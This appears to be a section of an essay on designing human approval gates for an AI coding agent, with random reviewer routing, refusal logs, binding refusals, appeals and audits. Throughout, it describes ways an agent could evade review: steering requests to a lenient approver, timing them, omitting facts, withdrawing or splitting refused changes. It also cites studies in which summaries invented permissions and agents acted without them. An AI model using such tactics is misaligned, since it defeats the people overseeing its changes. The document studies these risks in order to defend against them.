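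A strict rotation spreads the work more evenly than a random draw, but an agent that can see past assignments can predict it. If the agent has five requests ready, it can order them so that the doubtful one arrives on E's turn, which brings the chance of approval for a harmful change back to 60 percent. Load balancing is harder to predict, but because it counts unfinished reviews, it may send fewer requests to slow, careful reviewers.

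When assigning requests, GitHub skips anyone marked "Busy" and lets administrators exclude particular people from ever receiving them. If everyone is busy, the request stays with the whole team, and whoever answers first may decide it. A company that relies on this feature should check whether its strictest reviewers are often marked "Busy".

Other tools offer less. Izquierdo (2024) asked about Bitbucket, a rival code-hosting service, in *Is there a way to configure a Round Robin method*. An employee of Atlassian, which owns Bitbucket, replied that it had no such feature and suggested a fixed list of default reviewers. Products that handle approvals for agents, such as ZenSearch and Frontegg, also tend to choose approvers by rule, and Pan and Hou's system sends each request to approvers named in the tool's policy. A company using one of these could have its own router draw a name at random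 and enter it where the agent would have.

### What random routing costs

The most obvious drawback is that random assignment makes less use of expertise. If engineer F, who knows the payment code, joins the other five and the router draws from all six, F reviews only one payment change in six. About 2.6 percent of approved payment changes would then be harmful, compared with 1.1 percent if F reviewed them all. In a later summary of the Italian study, Vannutelli reports that the reform did more good where the auditors had more expertise, and suggests a possible trade-off between auditors' independence and their knowledge.

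The shop can still use F's knowledge if the company's own rules send every payment change to F and the router draws a second approver from the original five. If both must agree, 2.5 percent of harmful changes pass, and only about 0.3 percent of approved changes are harmful. The company could even let the agent suggest the first approver. At worst the agent would name E, and the second approver would still limit approvals to about 10 percent of harmful changes.

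Delay is harder to avoid. The engineer drawn may be in a meeting or asleep while a colleague is free. Limiting the draw to people on duty shortens the wait but shrinks the pool, and at night the shop's pool is only D. Random assignment also helps less when the pool is small. If only two people understand a system, a request that gets one second chance can reach both of them. The company could train a third person, borrow an approver from another team, or rely more on binding refusals than on random assignment for that system.

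### What it cannot fix

Random assignment can only make review as strict as the average approver. If all five engineers were as lenient as E, 60 percent of harmful changes would pass no matter who picked the approver. If they were like the testers in Anthropic's study, who let through 86 percent of dangerous commands, the company would do better to improve the quality of review or send people fewer requests.

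The agent also keeps some control over timing. It can send a request when A and B are on leave, or late in the day when everyone is tired. The router could counter the first tactic by drawing from everyone due at work over the next day or two and letting non-urgent requests wait, but it can't prevent engineers from being tired.

Even when approvers are assigned at random, the agent still writes the request they read. Because it must finish the text before the router picks an approver, it can no longer stress the outage to one engineer and the passing tests to another. But it can still leave the deleted database column out of the summary, whichever of the five engineers is picked.

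## Recording refusals and making them count

The online shop learns more when an engineer refuses a change than when an engineer approves one. An engineer drawn at random refuses 75 percent of harmful changes but only 5.4 percent of harmless ones, so a refusal is 13.9 times as likely for a harmful change. If one request in ten is harmful, a refusal raises the chance that the change is harmful from 10 to 61 percent. An approval is 3.8 times as likely for a harmless change, so it lowers that chance to 2.9 percent.

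Suppose a second randomly drawn engineer then approves the same change. Together, the two answers leave a 30 percent chance of harm, three times what it was before either review, because the refusal is stronger evidence than the approval. (The figure is 27 percent if half the harmful changes are well hidden, as in the earlier example.) If the agent hides the refusal, the company will see only the approval and believe the chance is 2.9 percent.

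The strength of a refusal also depends on who gives it:

| Engineer | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Likelihood ratio of a refusal (harmful to harmless) | Chance of harm after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 9.5 | 51% |
| B | 9.2 | 11 | 56% |
| C | 4.75 | 16 | 64% |
| D | 3.2 | 23 | 72% |
| E | 1.65 | 40 | 82% |

E almost never refuses a harmless change, so her refusal is the strongest evidence in the pool and the company should take notice of it. Her approval is the weakest evidence for the same reason.

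Real approvers show a similar imbalance. The participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action refused 59.7 percent of the overreaching actions and 5.9 percent of the necessary ones, a ratio of about 10. The ratio for their approvals was 2.3. Even the testers who blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands for Anthropic produced some useful refusals. If they turned down 3 percent of harmless prompts, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject, the ratio was about 4.5 for a refusal and 1.1 for an approval. But a refusal is less informative when people often refuse harmless changes. If the shop's engineers turned down 20 percent of them, a refusal would raise the chance of harm only to 29 percent.

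### What to record

A refusal log records refused, withdrawn and unanswered requests, and is kept outside the agent's control. The shop should log approvals in the same place, since refusals are hard to interpret without them.

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| The exact action the gate saved | Recognizing a repeat, and checking what later ran |
| The text the approver saw | Finding out whether the description changed between attempts |
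| The approver | Weighing the answer |
| How the approver was chosen: by draw, by rule, by the agent, or as a backup | Knowing which approval rates the company can compare |
| The answer: approved, refused, withdrawn or unanswered | Counting attempts that produced no decision |
| The reason for a refusal | Judging an appeal or a revised request |
| When the change was ready, and when the request, answer and action came | Spotting odd timing, and actions that ran before the answer |
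| Earlier requests from the same task | Following one proposal through several attempts |

A single withdrawal is weak evidence, but an agent that withdraws most of the requests that reach A and few of those that reach E is choosing its approver. An unanswered request reveals little about the change, but it does show which engineers are making the decisions.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code lists blocked actions under a "Recently denied" tab, where the user can retry one with manual approval. If the automatic classifier fails to produce a verdict, the software blocks the action but doesn't list it. That small gap is tolerable in a list meant for convenience, but the company would want a refusal log to include those cases, marked as undecided.

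### Keeping the record outside the agent

An agent that works for a long time runs out of room for its history. Many systems handle this with compaction, in which the model writes a summary, the software discards most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. The agent then has only the summary's account of earlier approvals and refusals.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested how reliable such summaries are. Two small openly available models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, worked on invented office and coding tasks, while a separate ledger recorded what they were allowed to do. On new tasks, two AI readers confirmed a false permission in 1 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B and 14 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b. The readers saw only summaries that a simple filter had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

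False permissions are rare at these rates, but many came from events that a refusal log would record. Of 42 false permissions that Chu traced, 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve. In one case, a man approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval, but the agent wrote in its summary that he had approved it on condition that a maintenance window was open. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and in two of those runs it renamed the folder.

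Chu reran 30 such cases four times each, and the agent acted without permission in 24 of the 120 runs. With neutral filler in place of the false sentences, it did so in 7, and with its full history it never did. Chu decided to pool these runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. The models were also much smaller than those most companies would use, so the exact rates may not apply to the shop's agent.

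Between 1 and 2.5 percent of the summaries also erred in the other direction by inventing a restriction, often after a refusal. In one case, the system had refused a request to publish to a misnamed target, and the summary included a requirement to get approval before publishing anything. An agent that misremembers refusals this way sends its approvers needless requests.

Giving the agent a correct copy of the record helps only partly. Chu planted a false approval in some summaries, and the agent took the tempting action in 53 of 142 runs. When the true permissions were added at the end, it still did so in 42. So the gate has to check the log itself before it releases an action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* makes a similar distinction for Claude Code. If a user tells the agent in conversation not to push code, that limit can be lost when compaction deletes the message. A deny rule in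 the settings blocks the action before the classifier sees it, and neither the classifier nor a later request from the user can override it.

The agent shouldn't be able to read the whole log, because it could learn which engineers are lenient. It needs to know that a change was refused and why, but it doesn't need to know which engineer refused it.

With a reliable record, the shop can tell the next approver about a refusal, make it binding, limit how many refusals an agent can receive, and audit the agent's behavior.

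### Telling the next approver

In California, a party that asked a judge for an order and failed to get it must disclose this when it asks again. Section 1008 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, as amended by the California Legislature's *AB 1067* (2011), requires the party to state under oath what it applied for before, when, to which judge, and what the judge decided. The party must also identify the new or different facts, circumstances or law that justify another application. If it leaves this out, a court can revoke any order the party obtains and can punish the violation as contempt. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1008* shows the same wording in force in August 2026.

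The shop can improve on this by having the gate attach the earlier refusal to the new request, instead of relying on the applicant's account. A second engineer who sees the refusal should start from a 61 percent chance that the change is harmful, instead of 10 percent. If she then approves the change by her usual standard, the chance of harm is still 30 percent. Installing it is worthwhile only if one harmful change does less damage to the company than about 2.3 needless refusals, so she needs better evidence than she would for a fresh request.

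The second engineer may simply copy the first engineer's refusal. Of 1,000 requests, randomly drawn engineers refuse 75 harmful changes and 49 harmless ones, so a refused change has a 61 percent chance of being harmful. A second, independent refusal would raise that chance to 96 percent. A copied refusal leaves it at 61 percent, but the log still contains two refusals, so a harmless change can look almost certainly harmful.

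To avoid this, the gate can ask the second engineer for her answer before showing her the first engineer's. She then sees the refusal and its reason, and may change her mind. The log keeps both of her answers. This resembles the pre-commitment that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. It takes more time, so the shop might reserve it for changes whose loss would be serious. A quicker method is to turn the objection into a question, such as whether any report still uses the deleted column, without telling her that a colleague refused. She may guess that someone did, but she can still check the objection herself.

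### Binding refusals and appeals

US surveillance law goes further than disclosure. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act set up a special court, now with 11 judges, to approve electronic surveillance. Under OpenJurist's text of *50 U.S.C. § 1803*, once one judge denies an application, no other judge on that court may hear it unless the full court sits together. The judge who denies it must immediately write down each reason. The government can then take the record to a separate three-judge court of review, and from there to the Supreme Court. The surveillance court must keep its records of applications, hearings and orders.

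The shop needs a similar rule, under which a refusal binds colleagues of the same rank, comes with a written reason, and can be appealed to someone else. As worded, the judges' rule applies only to applications a judge has denied, so it doesn't cover those the government withdraws before a decision. The shop's rule should cover both denied and withdrawn requests.

The two statutes show that lawmakers consider such rules workable, but they aren't evidence of how many bad applications the rules stop. For the shop, the invented approval rates at least allow a comparison. These are the shares of harmful changes that get through:

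| | The agent may ask again after a refusal | A refusal binds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the approver | 81% | 60% |
| A router draws the approver at random | 81% | 25% |

Binding refusals help even without a router, but the shop needs both remedies to reach 25 percent. If the engineers tend to miss the same things, both figures in the left column fall to 69 percent and those in the right column don't change.

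Binding refusals have a cost, since all 49 harmless changes that the engineers refuse out of every 1,000 requests stay refused. An appeal can rescue most of them, but its design matters a great deal. Suppose someone appeals every refusal:

| What follows a refusal | Harmful changes approved, out of 100 | Harmless changes lost, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the refusal is final | 25 | 49 |
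| One colleague, drawn at random, may approve | 45 | 2 |
| Two colleagues, drawn at random, must both approve | 29 | 5 |
| A senior engineer as strict and accurate as A may approve | 29 | 5 |

Appealing to a single colleague amounts to asking a second approver. A panel of two works about as well as a senior engineer, which is useful for a team that doesn't have one. These figures assume independent judgments, and a panel would do worse on well-hidden harm. In either case, there would be about 124 appeals per 1,000 requests. The shop could reduce that number by letting only the person who assigned the task appeal, since that person can also decide the change isn't worth the trouble.

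An engineer may also realize that a refusal was a mistake. The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Le Francois v. Goel* (2005). The defendants had asked a judge to rule for them without a trial, and the judge refused. More than a year later, some of them made the same request on the same grounds, and a different judge granted it.

The state's Supreme Court held that a party can't renew a request without new facts or law, but that a court may correct its own interim ruling if it gives both sides notice and a chance to argue. Lower courts had disagreed about repeated requests, and the Supreme Court rejected the view, held by some of them, that it made no difference whether a judge rethought a ruling unprompted or because a party had asked again. It left open when one judge may revisit another's ruling.

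The same distinction would suit the shop. The engineer who refused may reopen the request at any time, as long as the log records it, but the agent may not press her to reopen it unless it has something new to add. This lets her correct a mistake without giving the agent another chance at approval just for repeating its request.

### Limits on repeated refusals

A limit on refusals addresses a different problem, an agent that is refused repeatedly across many different actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the software goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the total continues through the session. Anthropic describes the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want.

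Anthropic has changed what happens when nobody is there to ask. At first, the software ended the run. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't execute, but Claude keeps working. This prevents a few mistaken blocks from ending a long job, but it also lets an unattended agent keep trying other actions past the limit.

The limit counts a classifier's denials, so the shop shouldn't use the same numbers for human refusals. The classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions, so an agent taking only harmless actions would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 of them. The shop's engineers refuse about 12 of every 100 requests, so a typical agent would reach twenty refusals after about 160 requests, or less than two working days. Three tries would also be far too many for a single change. If the agent could take one change to three randomly drawn engineers,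 60 percent of harmful changes would get through, the same as if it had gone straight to E.

A binding refusal already limits each change to one try. For the task as a whole, the shop could pause the agent after, say, three refusals in ten requests and bring in the person who assigned the work. Ten harmless requests would trigger this pause about 1.4 percent of the time, while ten harmful ones would almost always trigger it. The shop should count refusals per task, not per session, so that a restart doesn't reset the count.

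### When a reworded request is the same request

These rules work only if the gate can recognize a repeated request. The surveillance statute refers to "the same application" without defining it. California's courts have had to work out how much an applicant must change before a request no longer counts as a repeat.

In *Even Zohar Construction & Remodeling v. Bellaire Townhouses* (2015), a lawyer missed a deadline, which led to a $1.7 million judgment against his clients. He asked the trial judge to cancel the judgment and mostly blamed his staff. The judge didn't believe him and refused. Thirty-three days later he asked again, this time explaining that investigators had searched his office and he had become obsessed with recovering the files they took. The judge pointed out that he had known all this when he first asked, and she granted the request only because she thought an earlier case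 obliged her to. An appeals court reversed her decision, and the California Supreme Court agreed with the reversal.

Under section 1008, a fact the applicant left out before counts as new only if the applicant has a good explanation for the omission. The courts reasoned that applicants would otherwise have little reason to present all their evidence at the start.

In the shop, then, new wording, a new claim of urgency or a friendlier summary doesn't create a new request, but a test the agent has run since the refusal does, because it is a new fact. The hard case is a fact the agent could have mentioned but didn't, for example that the table it wants to delete is its own temporary copy. A court could refuse to hear such a fact to protect its time and be fair to the other side. The shop mainly cares whether the deletion would do harm, so it should accept the fact. But the request should go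 back to the engineer who refused, and the log should include the omission.

An agent can also get another chance at approval by splitting a refused request. Suppose an engineer refuses the checkout fix because it deletes a column, and the agent then sends the fix and the deletion as separate requests. If the gate treats the deletion as new, the chance of approval over the two attempts rises to 45 percent. Claude Code's classifier handles a limited case of this by treating a chain of joined commands as one action. It also judges a command by what it would do, so putting the command inside a script doesn't change the decision.

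The shop could do something similar by attaching each refusal to an effect. The engineer would mark what she objects to, here the deletion of that column, and the gate would then hold any request from the task with the same effect, however the agent words or divides it. The rest of the fix could go ahead. This depends on software that can work out a request's effects. The software will sometimes fail, but even imperfect matching helps a great deal. If the gate missed one repeat in five, and the agent tried once more after every refusal, 29 percent of harmful changes would get through instead of 45 percent.

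### How much reason to give the agent

Giving a reason for a refusal helps the agent repair its proposal, but it can also show the agent what the approver looks for. Claude Code originally gave the agent a reason for each block and told it to find a safer path without working around the block. In most sessions the agent now receives only the words "Blocked by classifier". This makes it harder for the agent to tailor its next attempt to the classifier, but also harder to fix the problem.

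A true reason can mislead if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations of denied requests in seven rule systems, some for access to software and some for US public benefits. In one example, a family's application for public housing fails because its assets exceed the limit and because it owns a suitable home. A language model's explanation included only the first problem. A family that fixed only that problem and reapplied would be denied again.

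In six of the seven systems, when two or more separate reasons blocked approval, fixing only one almost never changed the result. Arunkumar tested 20 models and found that 37 percent of explanations that gave at least one reason completely and correctly still left the applicant denied. Asking the models to list every applicable rule helped all the openly available models that had room to improve.

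These were fixed rules that a computer could check exactly, while an engineer's objections are partly a matter of judgment. The problem should still arise at the shop. If an engineer has three objections but mentions only one, the agent will fix it in good faith and be refused twice more. The agent will then look stubborn in the log despite having cooperated, and the extra refusals may push it over the limit.

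The shop could ask engineers to list everything about the action that would have to change, and send the agent that list. A comment like "The change deletes a column that the monthly report uses" helps the agent do better work. Comments like "I'd want to see the tests mentioned first" mostly help it write to that engineer's taste, so they can stay in the part of the log that only people read. Complete reasons take longer to write, which makes approving more tempting for a tired engineer. A checklist of common objections would keep the extra work small.

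### Auditing the log

The simplest audit counts how many requests each approver received. If an agent with no preference would have sent E about 20 of 100 requests (with a standard deviation of 4), but she received 60, the company needs an explanation.

Expertise may explain why E received more requests than the other engineers. If she built the payment system and 50 of the requests concerned payments, an agent that sent her all of those and spread the rest evenly would have sent her 50 + 10 = 60. The auditor can test this by checking the other 50 requests, of which E should have received about 10, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If she received 30 of them, expertise in payments doesn't explain the excess. The auditor should also check whether she received more of the changes that later caused trouble than the other engineers did.

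Small samples call for more caution. With only ten requests, each of the five engineers would receive two on average, but there is a 16 percent chance that one of them would receive five or more by luck alone. If a company investigated every such case, most would turn out to be due to chance.

The auditor can also use the log to look for changes that one engineer refused and another later approved without new facts or an appeal. If refusals are binding, there should be no such changes, and finding one indicates a fault in the matching or in the gate.

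An agent that goes straight to E will have few refusals on record, so a low number can be a warning sign. Engineers picked at random refuse about 12 of every 100 requests, while E refuses about 5. If an agent's refusals fall from 12 to 5 per 100, its work may have improved, or it may have started sending its requests to E. The auditor can tell which by having A or B review a random sample of the approved changes, without telling them that a colleague has already approved them.
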